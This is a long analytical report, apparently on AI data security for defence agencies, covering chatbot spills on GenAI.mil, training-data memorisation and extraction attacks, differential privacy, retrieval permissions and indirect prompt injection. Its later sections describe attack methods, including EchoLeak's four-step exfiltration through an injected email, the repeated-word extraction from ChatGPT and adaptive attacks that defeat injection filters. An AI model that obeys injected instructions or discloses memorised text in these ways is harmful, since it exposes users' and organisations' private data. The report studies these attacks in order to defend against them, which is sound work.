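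In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515*, the U.S. Congress required the department to add AI content to its mandatory cybersecurity training by 18 December 2026. The requirement applies to service members and civilian employees but does not mention contractors, who can also use GenAI.mil. Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* that in November a senior official announced that AI would become a training requirement for the department's cybersecurity workforce, which has about 240,000 positions. That is a small part of a workforce of three million.

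### How many mistakes to expect

Even careful users will cause many spills on a large platform. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 people each enter five prompts a day, and one prompt in 1,000 contains something the system may not hold. They would cause 500 spills a day across 500,000 prompts. If training cut the error rate to one in 10,000, there would still be 50 a day.

The invented volume is realistic. By May 2026 GenAI.mil had processed more than 57 million prompts (CDO Magazine, 2026), an average of about 350,000 a day since its launch. Users had also uploaded 6.9 million documents, and one document can contain far more sensitive text than a typed question. The daily volume has probably grown since then, because by September about 500,000 people were using the platform nearly every day, as Harper (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*. The weak point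 of the calculation is the error rate, which is a guess.

### Permitted texts that reveal a secret together

Consider an invented example in which four people from the same brigade use an assistant for routine paperwork. None of them enters anything classified.

| Entry | What it shows | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel order | The brigade needs three times its usual fuel by 3 May | A training exercise |
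| Email cancelling leave | Nobody may be away from 5 May to 30 June | An inspection |
| Port booking | A ship will load 200 vehicles on 6 May | Vehicles going away for repair |
| Spare-parts list | The brigade wants sand filters and desert tyres | Restocking |

Together, the entries suggest that the brigade will ship 200 vehicles to a desert in the first week of May and stay for about eight weeks. The port booking gives the place of departure, and the parts list narrows the destination. The deployment may well be classified, though each of the four people followed the rules.

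Several weak clues can add up to strong evidence. Suppose the brigade has a 1 in 50 chance of deploying in a given month, and each of the four entries is five times as likely before a deployment as at other times. The odds of a deployment start at 1 to 49. One entry raises them to 5 to 49, a probability of about 9 per cent. If the entries are independent clues, all four multiply the starting odds by 5 × 5 × 5 × 5, or 625, which raises them to 625 to 49, a probability of about 93 per cent. In practice the entries are not fully independent, since a large exercise abroad could explain all four, so an analyst should be less certain than this. But the army may want to hide a large exercise too.

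Spies could combine such details before chatbots, but fuel orders, leave records, port bookings and parts lists usually sit in separate systems with separate permissions, and a spy would need access to all four. If the staff who enter these details all use the same assistant, its logs may hold everything together, along with names and times. GenAI.mil has persistent chat histories, which are useful to staff but also preserve the entries for anyone who gains access to them. Software that searches by meaning could find the related conversations even if they share no keywords.

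Summaries make the search even easier, because a model that condenses a 40-page transport file will probably keep the dates, places and quantities an analyst would look for. A user may also add that the parts must arrive "before we sail", a detail that would never appear on the order form.

Lt. Col. Clay Johnson applies a similar argument to strategic thinking in *An Emerging Risk*. He imagines a student at a military college who asks a chatbot how China would respond to a resupply operation at Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea. The question suggests what American officers worry about, and the follow-up questions show how they reason. Johnson calls the pattern across many such prompts a "cognitive fingerprint". In his view, GenAI.mil protects prompts better than a public service but also collects far more of them in one place, which makes it a more valuable target.

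Johnson does not cite a case in which a foreign service has done this. The prompts would also be hard to interpret, because a student may be following an assignment and an officer may be testing an idea that nobody intends to use. His concern about concentration is more convincing than the idea that prompts reveal how American leaders think. An intruder who could read a planning staff's logs would learn a lot from the questions, even without a theory of how Americans think.

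### Comparing the protections

Agencies can combine several measures, and each has a different weakness.

| Measure | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on public chatbots | Use on office computers, if the network blocks the services | Personal phones, home computers and approved exceptions |
| Approved internal tool | Copies going to a public service | Classified text and revealing combinations |
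| Filter at the gateway | Marked files and recognisable patterns, such as identity numbers | Retyped or reworded text and revealing combinations |
| Marking of documents | Mistakes by people and filters that rely on the markings | Text with a missing or wrong marking, or copied without it |
| Short log retention | A build-up of old entries | Recent entries and copies saved elsewhere |
| Training | Mistakes caused by not knowing the rules | Haste, habit and combinations that no single user can see |

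Bans may push some staff to unapproved tools, but the evidence is anecdotal. Several service members told DefenseScoop that they or their colleagues had used only public chatbots for administrative work before GenAI.mil arrived. This suggests that people look for a tool when they lack an approved one, but not that a ban makes them more likely to do so. The Gottumukkala case shows that people can still want a public chatbot when an approved one exists.

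A ban on one service can have a different purpose. In October 2026 DHS ordered civilian agencies to remove the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, partly because it sends data to servers in China, according to *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Derek Johnson, 2026). Staff with another good chatbot lose little from such a ban, so they have less reason to look for a way around it.

Because spills are rare, even an accurate filter can raise far more false alarms than it catches spills. In the earlier example of 500,000 prompts and 500 spills a day, a filter that catches 90 per cent of the spills but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless prompts would catch 450 spills and raise 4,995 false alarms, or about 11 for each spill caught. If the filter blocks every flagged prompt, staff will grow impatient with it. If people review the flagged prompts instead, they will have to read thousands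 of their colleagues' prompts, some of them sensitive. A filter that looks only for clear markings would raise fewer false alarms but miss more spills.

Keeping logs lets investigators find out what a user entered, but it also gives thieves a valuable target. In an example for a department of 500 people, NCSC-IE recommends recording the full text of every prompt and answer, with the user's identity, and reviewing the logs monthly for signs of misuse. It leaves the retention period to the department's existing policy. As a compromise, the department could delete the text of ordinary conversations after a few months but keep the record of who used the system and when. Splitting the logs by unit, and requiring a second person to approve any search across units, would also make it harder to find combinations of entries from different units.

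The Irish example combines most of the measures in the table. Staff may enter public information and non-sensitive drafts but not personal data, case files or classified material. They must complete training before they get access, and where the product allows it, the software restricts which files they can upload. One reason for providing an approved chatbot is to reduce the use of unapproved ones, so the department checks each month whether staff are still using them. An agency could use the same check to measure whether its staff are switching. The guidelines are advisory and the department is imaginary, so the example does not show how well the combination works.

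Michael Aaron Cody argues in Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* that people become careless as using a friendly tool becomes a habit, and that training cannot solve this. He cites research in which people often disclosed more to conversational software than to other people or questionnaires. Users disclosed more when the software felt anonymous, so the findings may apply less to staff who log in under their own names. His argument supports using technical limits as well as training, but it does not show that training is useless, especially for people who do not yet know the rules.

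### After a spill

Agencies already have procedures for spills, and the control IR-9 requires them to identify the information, isolate the affected system and erase the information from it. For a chatbot, the steps might be:

1. The user stops typing and reports the spill by another channel, without repeating the sensitive text.
2. Security staff identify the information, its owner and its classification.
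3. Administrators block access to the conversation, its attachments and any agent or search index that uses them.
4. They trace where copies have gone.
5. They erase the copies and keep any evidence on a system approved for it.
6. The information's owner assesses the damage, including who may have read the text.

The user should not just delete the conversation, because doing so may clear it from the screen but leave the log intact, and can make the spill harder to trace.

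Finding every copy is the hardest step. A single secret paragraph may be in the chat history, the gateway's logs, an uploaded file, the search index and the backups. The model may have repeated it in an answer that the user then pasted into an email. A saved project, a custom chatbot or the weights of any model trained on the conversation may also contain a copy.

If a user has entered a secret paragraph, searching for its exact words will miss a summary that gives the same facts in different words. Security staff also cannot type the paragraph into an ordinary search tool on an unclassified network, because that would cause a second spill. They can instead start with the user's name and the time of the entry, then follow the conversation's identifier through the logs. This works only if the system records where each answer and file goes next.

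When staff enter documents into a public service, the agency cannot search for the copies and has to ask the supplier to delete them. Grassley asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing Gottumukkala's documents, and if not, why not. A supplier's confirmation of deletion would not cover copies the user had saved or shared.

The agency also depends on people reporting their mistakes. DHS policy requires security officials to investigate exposures of "official use" documents and consider disciplinary action, according to Eastern Eye. NCSC-IE instead suggests retraining, clearer rules or tighter upload limits when staff submit prohibited content. Discipline may be right for deliberate misuse, but if honest mistakes put careers at risk, staff may not report them, and copies of the exposed material could keep spreading.

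When entries reveal something sensitive only in combination, administrators have no single entry to delete. In the deployment example, they could delete all four conversations, but the original fuel order and port booking would rightly remain in their own systems. If an outsider may already have read the logs, deleting them will not help, and the commander may have to change the date or route of the deployment.

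## Keeping sensitive training text from being recovered

A spill is hardest to clean up once a model has been trained on the text, because the right prompt may make the model reproduce it. This risk comes from memorisation, in which a model stores training text closely enough for someone to extract it. Any agency that fine-tunes a model on its own documents runs this risk, even if nobody has made a mistake.

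### Why training stores exact passages

During training, a language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) in a passage from the tokens before it, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the correct token more likely next time. Over millions of passages, the model mostly learns general patterns, such as which words tend to follow "the vehicle requires". But no general pattern predicts a random serial number, so the model can get better at predicting one only if its weights store the number itself.

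Even a small model can reveal sensitive text from its training data. In an experiment from *The Secret Sharer* (2018), researchers added one sentence containing a social security number to a collection of financial news, then trained a model on it that was too small to store the whole collection. When they entered the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model supplied the rest. They had stopped training when the model predicted new text best, so excessive training was not the cause.

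Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured what makes memorisation worse. They gave models the beginnings of training passages and checked whether the models reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points. Passages that appeared more often in the training data were easier to recover, though models also reproduced some that had been repeated only a few times. The largest model, with 6 billion weights, completed 33 per cent of the passages from a prompt of 50 tokens and 65 per cent from one of 450. The researchers deliberately oversampled repeated passages, so these percentages would be too high for ordinary text.

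Prompt length matters for official documents because many follow templates. An outsider who knows the standard opening of a readiness report already has part of a good prompt for recovering the rest. An agency could limit prompt length, but its staff need long prompts to summarise documents.

### What an attacker can learn

Recovering the text is the most direct attack on training data, but an attacker can also learn something without seeing the exact words.

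| Attack | What the attacker learns | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The wording of a training passage | A paragraph from a patrol report |
| Membership inference | Whether a particular record was in the training data | Whether an agency holds a copy of a foreign document |
| Model inversion | A rough picture of the data, not exact records | The typical profile of people in an informant file |

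Membership inference reveals the least, and the attacker must already have the record being tested. It could still matter to an intelligence agency, since a foreign government might use it to find out which of its own documents the agency has obtained.

Membership inference attacks work poorly on models trained on huge collections. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) tested one of the strongest methods on models with up to a billion weights. In practical settings it scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Fine-tuned models can be much more exposed. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) report scores above 0.96 for several small models, although they used a different method and planted some of the records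 many times.

### Early extractions from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

A model can memorise a few passages of its training text exactly and still predict new text about as well, on average, as its training text. Researchers once widely assumed that models trained on very large collections memorised almost nothing, because their average performance on the two kinds of text was similar.

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) tested whether training text could be recovered from OpenAI's GPT-2. They generated 600,000 samples of text and ranked them by signs of memorisation, such as GPT-2 giving a passage a much higher probability than a smaller model did. They selected 1,800 of the highest-ranked samples, searched the web for matches and had OpenAI check its training data. They found memorised text in 604 of the selected samples, including 32 with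 contact details, half of which belonged to private individuals.

The same team found a document in which some web addresses appeared more often than others. The largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, reproduced every address that appeared at least 33 times. The smallest version reproduced none of them from the same prompt.

ChatGPT at first seemed safer. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared its output with nine terabytes of public web text. Under a simple attack, only 0.02 per cent of the output belonged to copied passages of 50 tokens or more. But when they asked the model to repeat a single word endlessly, it sometimes broke off after many repetitions and produced unrelated text, some of it copied from the training data. With $200 of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 different copied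 passages. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9 per cent contained memorised details of real people.

The attack worked because training ChatGPT to behave as an assistant had hidden the memorised text without removing it. A standard test would have missed most of that text. When Nasr and colleagues prompted the model with the beginnings of 1,000 passages they had already extracted, it completed only 3.5 per cent of them exactly. The attack did not work on the other commercial models they tried, but the ChatGPT result shows why a failed extraction is weak evidence that a model has memorised nothing.

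### Newer commercial models

In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models that newer versions have since replaced. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue and kept asking for more. Without any trick to get past their safeguards, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word, and Grok 3 70.3 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 per cent after the team tried 258 altered versions of the request. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 versions and stopped after the first chapter.

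These results show that models can memorise hundreds of pages of text and that safeguards on commercial products do not reliably prevent its recovery. But most of the team's experiments recovered 10 per cent of a book or less, and they mainly used books that another model had already memorised. A famous novel is also widely copied and quoted online. An internal report that has never left a government network should not be in a commercial model's original training data, though a leaked document that many websites have copied might be.

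Officials should check how researchers measured any claimed leak. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, disputes a paper that reported recovering up to 90 per cent of some books from fine-tuned models. The disputed paper counted matches of only five words. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches may be coincidences. The prompts also included detailed summaries of the target passages. Cooper accepts that the disputed paper recovered some genuine passages of several hundred words, and that fine-tuning can bring out text from a model's earlier training.

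### Models fine-tuned on sensitive text

The results on fine-tuning are more relevant to an agency's own documents. Noor and colleagues added 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between one and 50 times, to the training data of four models with one to two billion weights. They then prompted the models with the text that came just before each address or number.

With ten copies of each detail, Gemma-2-2B reproduced 88.1 per cent of the details and LLaMA-3.2-1B reproduced 64.4 per cent. Gemma-3-1B reproduced almost none with ten copies but 61.7 per cent with 50. In a separate check, the researchers varied the number of copies of the same 50 details, and Gemma-2-2B reproduced none after one copy, 36 per cent after five and 90 per cent after ten.

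Ten copies of a detail can easily build up in an office where people quote earlier emails in every reply. Training also went through the data three times, so the model processed each of those details 30 times. An agency that counts only the copies in its files will underestimate the repetition.

The models were small and were trained partly to find personal details in text, which may have made extraction easier. Larger models could behave differently, but the earlier findings on model size give no reason to assume they would memorise less.

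### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect a trained model. Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

For example, S could be the set of all models that reveal a certain patrol route in response to a certain prompt. The formula limits how much more likely training is to produce such a model when the data include the record with the route. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small amount by which the probability may exceed the limit set by ε. Noor and colleagues set δ at 0.00001.

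Suppose a model trained without the record has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the route by luck. Leaving δ aside, ε = 1 allows that chance to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), to 2.7 in 10,000. With ε = 8, the factor is about 2,981, so the chance could reach about 30 per cent. These are upper limits, and the real risk may be much lower, but an official who reads only that a model is "differentially private" cannot tell which limit the developer has guaranteed.

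The formula covers one record, but a secret may appear in many. If it appears in ten, removing them all can change the probability by a factor of up to e^(10ε), because each removal can change it by up to e^ε. With ε = 1, that limit is about 22,026, which is weaker protection than a single record gets with ε = 8. The allowance δ also grows.

Developers usually apply differential privacy by limiting how far each record can move the weights in one training step (clipping) and then adding random noise. Noor and colleagues tested this at ε = 3, 5 and 8 and recovered none of the planted details, even those with 50 copies. The formal guarantee cannot explain this result, because for 50 copies at ε = 5 it allows the probability of a given outcome to change by a factor of e^250, a number with 109 digits. In practice, the noise gave more protection than the guarantee requires, at least against the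 attacks they tried.

Clipping without noise was unreliable. On Gemma-3-1B, it raised extraction of details with 50 copies from 61.7 to 83.3 per cent. VaultGemma-1B was originally trained with differential privacy, but after ordinary fine-tuning it still reproduced 45.8 per cent of the details with 50 copies.

The protection also made the models less useful. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, LLaMA-3.2-1B's accuracy fell from 79 to 47 per cent at ε = 5, and Gemma-2-2B's fell from 87 to 74 per cent. Guessing would score about 33 per cent.

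An agency could instead treat all the documents about one operation as a single record. The guarantee would then cover the operation, but someone would have to find every document that mentions it, and limiting the influence of such large records would probably reduce accuracy further.

### Testing with planted secrets

The usual minimum of 50 tokens is no help with a password or a door code, which is far shorter. Testers can instead plant invented secrets in the training data and measure whether the model has memorised them. *The Secret Sharer* introduced this method. For an agency, the steps might be:

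1. Testers write a sentence that ends in a six-digit depot code and choose the code at random.
2. They add the sentence to a copy of the training data, and add other sentences with different codes ten or 50 times.
3. They train a test model with the same settings as the real one.
4. They calculate how probable the model makes each of the million possible codes and find the rank of the true one.

The result, called exposure, equals log2(number of possible codes) − log2(rank of the true code). If the true code ranks first among 1,000,000, its exposure is log2(1,000,000) − log2(1), or about 19.9 bits, the maximum. A rank of 1,000 gives about 10 bits, and a rank of 500,000 gives 1 bit. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, explains that a model that has memorised nothing scores about 1 on average. By luck alone, a code would rank in the top 1,000 in only one test in 1,000,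 so an exposure of 10 bits is a strong sign of memorisation.

A model may not produce the code when asked, even if the code's exposure is high. In one experiment in *The Secret Sharer*, a planted nine-digit number ranked first among a billion possibilities, yet the model's most likely first digit was wrong. An attacker who knew the first few digits could still have recovered the rest. Noor and colleagues found that exposure was a weak guide to which details they could extract, scoring 0.69 compared with 0.5 for guessing. Testers should therefore try to extract the secrets as well as measure their exposure.

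The way testers plant a secret in training data can change whether a model memorises it. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to give answers that contained a planted code. When the code was also in the input, the models could copy it, and they often failed to recall it later without that input. When the code appeared only in the answer, they sometimes memorised it after only a few repetitions. A model trained to summarise reports may therefore store fewer secrets than one trained to answer questions about the same reports from memory, so finding no memorised secrets in the first would not show that the second is safe.

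Whether a planted secret appears memorised can depend on the other secrets planted with it. In the same study, codes that appeared only twice seemed memorised when the training data also contained codes with up to 64 copies. When every code appeared twice, this sign of memorisation disappeared. Codes that appeared late in training also tended to leave a stronger trace. An agency should therefore vary the number and position of its planted secrets and make them resemble its real ones. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026), a study of models for teams that respond to computer security incidents, used network addresses and device names as planted secrets.

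### Fine-tuning or a searchable store

The surest way to prevent memorisation is to leave sensitive text out of the training data and keep it in a searchable store for retrieval.

| | Fine-tuning | Searchable store |
|---|---|---|
| Who may obtain the text | Potentially anyone who can use the model | Users with permission, if the search software checks it |
| Deleting a document | Train again without it | Remove it from the store, index and backups |
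| Updating a fact | Train again | Replace the document |
| Best suited to | Style, formats and specialist vocabulary | Facts that change or need a source |

Maintenance records belong in the store because they change daily and each unit may be allowed to see only its own. Doctrine that every user may read is a better candidate for fine-tuning. An agency can combine the two by training on the doctrine and retrieving the records.

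The choice is harder when a skill seems to require sensitive examples, such as writing intelligence reports in the correct format. The agency could first have staff write invented reports and test whether a model trained on them is good enough. It could also try prompt-based tuning, which typically learns a small set of extra inputs and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports consistently low memorisation with this approach and more with methods that changed the weights, especially in larger models. The study measured memorisation by membership inference, so its results do not directly show how much text an attacker could extract.

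### Preparing sensitive text for training

If the agency still needs to train on sensitive text, it should first remove duplicates. That would have helped with the details that appeared ten times in the tests on small models. Software that looks for identical files will miss an email quoted inside other emails. GPT-2's developers had removed duplicate documents, but web addresses repeated within a single page remained. Software that compares shorter passages would catch more copies, though not ten reports that describe the same operation in different words.

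Redaction removes names, numbers and other details before training. It has to cover the training inputs, such as questions and documents, as well as the answers the model learns to give. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, warn that models can expose personal details that appeared only in the inputs. Redaction works best for details with a recognisable form, such as phone numbers. A report with every name removed may still identify a unit by describing an event that only that unit took part in.

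The agency should also train a separate model for each classification level. If it trained one model on both secret and unclassified documents, a user without a secret clearance might extract a secret passage. Search permissions would not prevent this because the passage would come from the model's weights. Separate models are not always enough, because two officers may both have secret clearances while only one is allowed to know about a particular operation. The agency should either restrict a model trained on documents about that operation to people who may read all of them, or keep the documents in the store and not train on them.

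### Protecting the weights

Yorkman and Reith expect any model trained on classified data to be classified itself. They cite no rule requiring this, but the extraction results support it. An agency should treat the weights as at least as sensitive as the most sensitive document used to train them. The weights may need a higher classification if the documents reveal more together than they do separately, as ordinary fuel orders and port bookings can reveal a deployment.

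The principle also applies to adapters, which are small files of extra weights that change how a larger model behaves. Many teams fine-tune by training only an adapter, as Noor and colleagues did. The original model may be public, but an adapter trained on secret reports can contain memorised parts of them. Adapters are easy to copy, and someone who doesn't know where one came from could move it to an unclassified computer.

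An attacker with stolen weights also has more options than one limited to a chatbot. The attacker can make unlimited attempts without leaving entries in the agency's logs, calculate the probability the model assigns to any guess and train the model further. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, used further training to recover email addresses that models had learned but no longer readily produced. The models themselves generated the new training examples, so the real addresses were not needed. Recovery rose by 6 to 21 percentage points across six models.

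When Li and colleagues applied the same adapters to a model that had once learned the addresses, recovery rose from 42 to 63 per cent. A matching model that had never been trained on the addresses showed no gain, which ruled out simple guessing as the explanation. The method worked much less well on random pairings, where a person's name gave no clue to the answer, so it may threaten passwords less than email addresses.

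### Removing text after training

Unlearning methods adjust a trained model so that it stops producing certain text. They are attractive after a spill because they cost less than retraining. But the model may still store traces of the text, and Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary fine-tuning reversed the apparent forgetting. One unlearning method made their own attack much weaker, so unlearning can reduce the risk. It does not prove that the text is gone, however, and is therefore a poor reason to move a model to a lower classification level.

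A safer response is to withdraw the model, return to the last version from before the spill, and repeat the later training without the sensitive text. If the text entered only through an adapter, the team can delete the adapter and train a new one. Both options require the agency to have kept a clean earlier version and a list of the documents used to train each later version.

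## Limiting what the model can retrieve, obey and do

Keeping sensitive documents in a searchable store rather than in the training data prevents the model from memorising them, but it protects them only if the search software leaves out passages the user is not authorised to read. Telling the model in the prompt to keep a passage secret makes it less likely to repeat the passage, but it could still do so.

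### Whose permissions the search uses

The search software can log in to the document store with the user's access rights or with a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. A shared service account is easier to set up because one login can read everything. Suppose a captain asks which vehicles will miss the June exercise. The store holds her battalion's maintenance schedule, another battalion's schedule, and a memo that only five brigade planners may read.

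| Step | With the captain's rights | With a shared service account |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Covers only documents the captain may read | Covers the whole store |
| Prompt | Contains her battalion's schedule | Contains both schedules and a paragraph of the memo |
| Answer | Four of her vehicles are overdue for repair | Four of her vehicles are overdue, but there will be no exercise because the brigade is deploying |
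| Store's access record | Names the captain | Names the service account |

With the service account, the captain learns of the deployment by asking a reasonable question, and the store's own record does not show who asked.

A service account can still be safe if the software filters every search by the captain's rights, but a single mistake in that filter would expose the whole store. If the store receives the captain's identity instead, it can enforce her rights without relying on the software's filter. The filter should also run before the software ranks the passages. If the software picks the ten closest passages and then removes eight that the captain may not read, only two reach the prompt, even if the store has other useful passages she may read.

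Searching with the captain's rights does not help if those rights are too broad. A folder that someone mistakenly opened to the whole brigade does little harm while nobody knows about it, but an assistant that searches by meaning will find it for anyone who asks a related question. An agency should therefore review who can read its shared folders before connecting an assistant to them.

Search software can also rely on out-of-date permissions, because it often keeps its own copy of them to avoid the delay of checking the original system for every document. If a planner loses access to the memo on Monday and the software updates its copy on Sundays, the planner can still find the memo for six days. The software could close this gap by checking current permissions in the original system for just the few passages it is about to put in the prompt.

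When software splits a document into passages, a marking at the top of a page does not automatically stay with a paragraph from the middle. The software has to attach the marking to every passage.

Summaries can outlast the documents they came from. If a planner has the assistant summarise the memo and saves the result in a shared project, the summary has new readers and may have no marking. The search software may later retrieve it as a source, even after the memo is deleted. The software could give each saved answer the strictest marking among its sources and list those sources, so that administrators can find the summary when they withdraw the memo. However, answers drawn from many documents would often carry a stricter marking than they need.

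### The Copilot label fault

Correct markings do not help if the software fails to enforce them. In early 2026 Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, summarised emails that their owners had labelled confidential. Customers had set up data loss prevention policies (rules that stop software from processing or sending certain material) to prevent this.

Willing (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*, reports that the fault, tracked as CW1226324, first became known on 21 January. It affected the "work tab" of Copilot Chat, which read messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* attributes the fault to a code error. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that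 inboxes were unaffected. However, sent replies often quote the emails they answer, so Copilot could have read incoming text too.

Microsoft confirmed the fault on 18 February and said it had deployed a fix worldwide. It also said nobody had seen information they were not already authorised to see, which is plausible because people can normally read their own sent emails and drafts. But Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026), an anonymous blog post, reasonably objects that Microsoft's assurance misses the purpose of the labels. An investigator may be entitled to read a case file that agency policy keeps out of AI systems, and a summary of it creates a new copy in the chat history. An agency could catch this kind of fault early by putting a harmless labelled email in a test mailbox and regularly asking the assistant about it.

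The same kind of policy can exclude emails from outside the organisation, according to a Microsoft notice. This protects against a different danger, that a message the assistant is allowed to read contains an attacker's instructions.

### Why models follow instructions in documents

An outsider who cannot log in to an assistant may still influence it by sending a document that it will read, an attack called indirect prompt injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may do so.

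Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which typed text runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping the command and the text separate. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C argues that language models allow no such separation, because they process instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. Markers and training only change how likely a model is to follow an instruction in a document. He therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

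David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker does not have. Unlike an ordinary program, a language model cannot be repaired to prevent such tricks. Its owner should assume that an attacker may be able to use every tool connected to it, and limit the tools accordingly. If the remaining risk is too high, he says, a language model may be wrong for the job.

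Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, do place prompt injection in the same family as SQL injection. They say that separating commands from data worked against the older attacks, while trying to recognise malicious input failed. The disagreement makes little practical difference, because they also accept that developers cannot enforce this separation inside a language model. Both sources recommend using ordinary software around the model to allow or block each action by fixed rules.

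### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) showed how an outsider could turn an injected instruction into a theft of data. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded to get past Microsoft's filter for injected text.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Its search retrieves the email and adds it to the prompt, along with internal material.
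3. Copilot follows the instructions and writes private details from the prompt into a web address in its answer.
4. The employee's software requests that address, and the attacker's server records the details.

Microsoft tried to remove outside links from Copilot's answers, but the attack got around this too, according to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak*. The more common version of the attack requires the user to click the link, but EchoLeak was "zero-click", which is possible when software requests an address automatically, for example to display an image.

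Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished the patch in May, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Information Security Buzz notes that customers did not have to do anything because Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. Customers also could not protect themselves in the four months before the patch because they did not know about the flaw.

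The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, but there is no evidence that criminals or spies used it, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. Microsoft says attackers did not access customers' data, as Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Microsoft runs the servers.

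Searching with the employee's own access rights would have limited the loss in EchoLeak to documents the employee could read, but it would not have prevented the attack, because the attacker was after those documents. Willison (2025), the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, had seen similar attacks in about a dozen products. All of them combined access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. A system should not combine these three without a check. In EchoLeak, keeping outside email out of Copilot's search, or preventing its answers from triggering requests to outside addresses, would have blocked the attack.

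### How well filters and training work

Developers usually test a defence with a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker can change an attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used attacks that changed in this way to test 12 defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, ran software that proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. More than 500 people also took part in a contest to break some of the defences.

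The original evaluations of most of the 12 defences reported almost no successful attacks, but the new attacks succeeded against most of the 12 more than 90 per cent of the time. In a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them. The researchers gave the attackers plenty of computing power, so the results show that the defences can fail but don't measure how often they fail in daily use.

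The simplest defences change only the prompt, by marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it. As few as 1 per cent of fixed attacks got past these defences, but more than 95 per cent of attacks adapted to them did. One successful attack presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task, so repeating the request did not help.

Filters are separate programs that check a text for injected instructions before the model reads it. Nasr and colleagues got past three of them more than 90 per cent of the time and a fourth, PIGuard, 71 per cent. They could see the filters' confidence scores, which an outsider normally cannot. But many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office policies, and a filter strict enough to block them would also block many genuine ones.

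*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much useful work is lost to defences. Its 60 tasks involve shopping, managing software projects and everyday errands, and each includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a web page asking the user to log in first. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, a filter from the company Protect AI cut the attack success rate from 37.8 to 0.9 per cent. But without any attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 53 per cent to zero, because the filter could not distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. Military paperwork could cause the same problem, since orders, checklists and forms consist largely of instructions.

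A filter can also look safer than it is when it is tested only on fixed attacks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on one set of GPT-4o-mini tasks but let through 11.7 per cent of adapted attacks, and it more than halved the share of tasks completed. Filters are still worth having against crude attacks. Anthropic reports that improved safeguards around Claude Opus 4.5 cut successful attacks in a web browser from 8.0 to 1.4 per cent, even against a test attacker that could adapt and had 100 attempts in each setting.

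Developers can also train the model itself to resist attacks, as Meta did with Meta SecAlign. The model did well in the AgentDyn tests, completing 55 per cent of tasks when it was not under attack and resisting about 91 per cent of fixed attacks. But when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to the model, 96 per cent succeeded.

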